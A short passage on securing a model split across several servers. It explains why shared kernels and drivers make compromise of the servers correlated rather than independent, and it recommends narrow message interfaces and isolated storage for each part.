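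Splitting a model across several servers adds little protection if they all run the same kernel and driver, because one exploit probably works on all of them. If an attacker has a 0.5 chance of compromising each of eight such servers, the chance of getting all eight parts stays close to 50%, whereas it would be 0.4% if the chances were independent. The servers must also exchange data constantly to run the model, which gives an intruder on one of them a route to the others. Splitting helps more if each server accepts only the few kinds of message the model needs and cannot read the stored files for the other parts.
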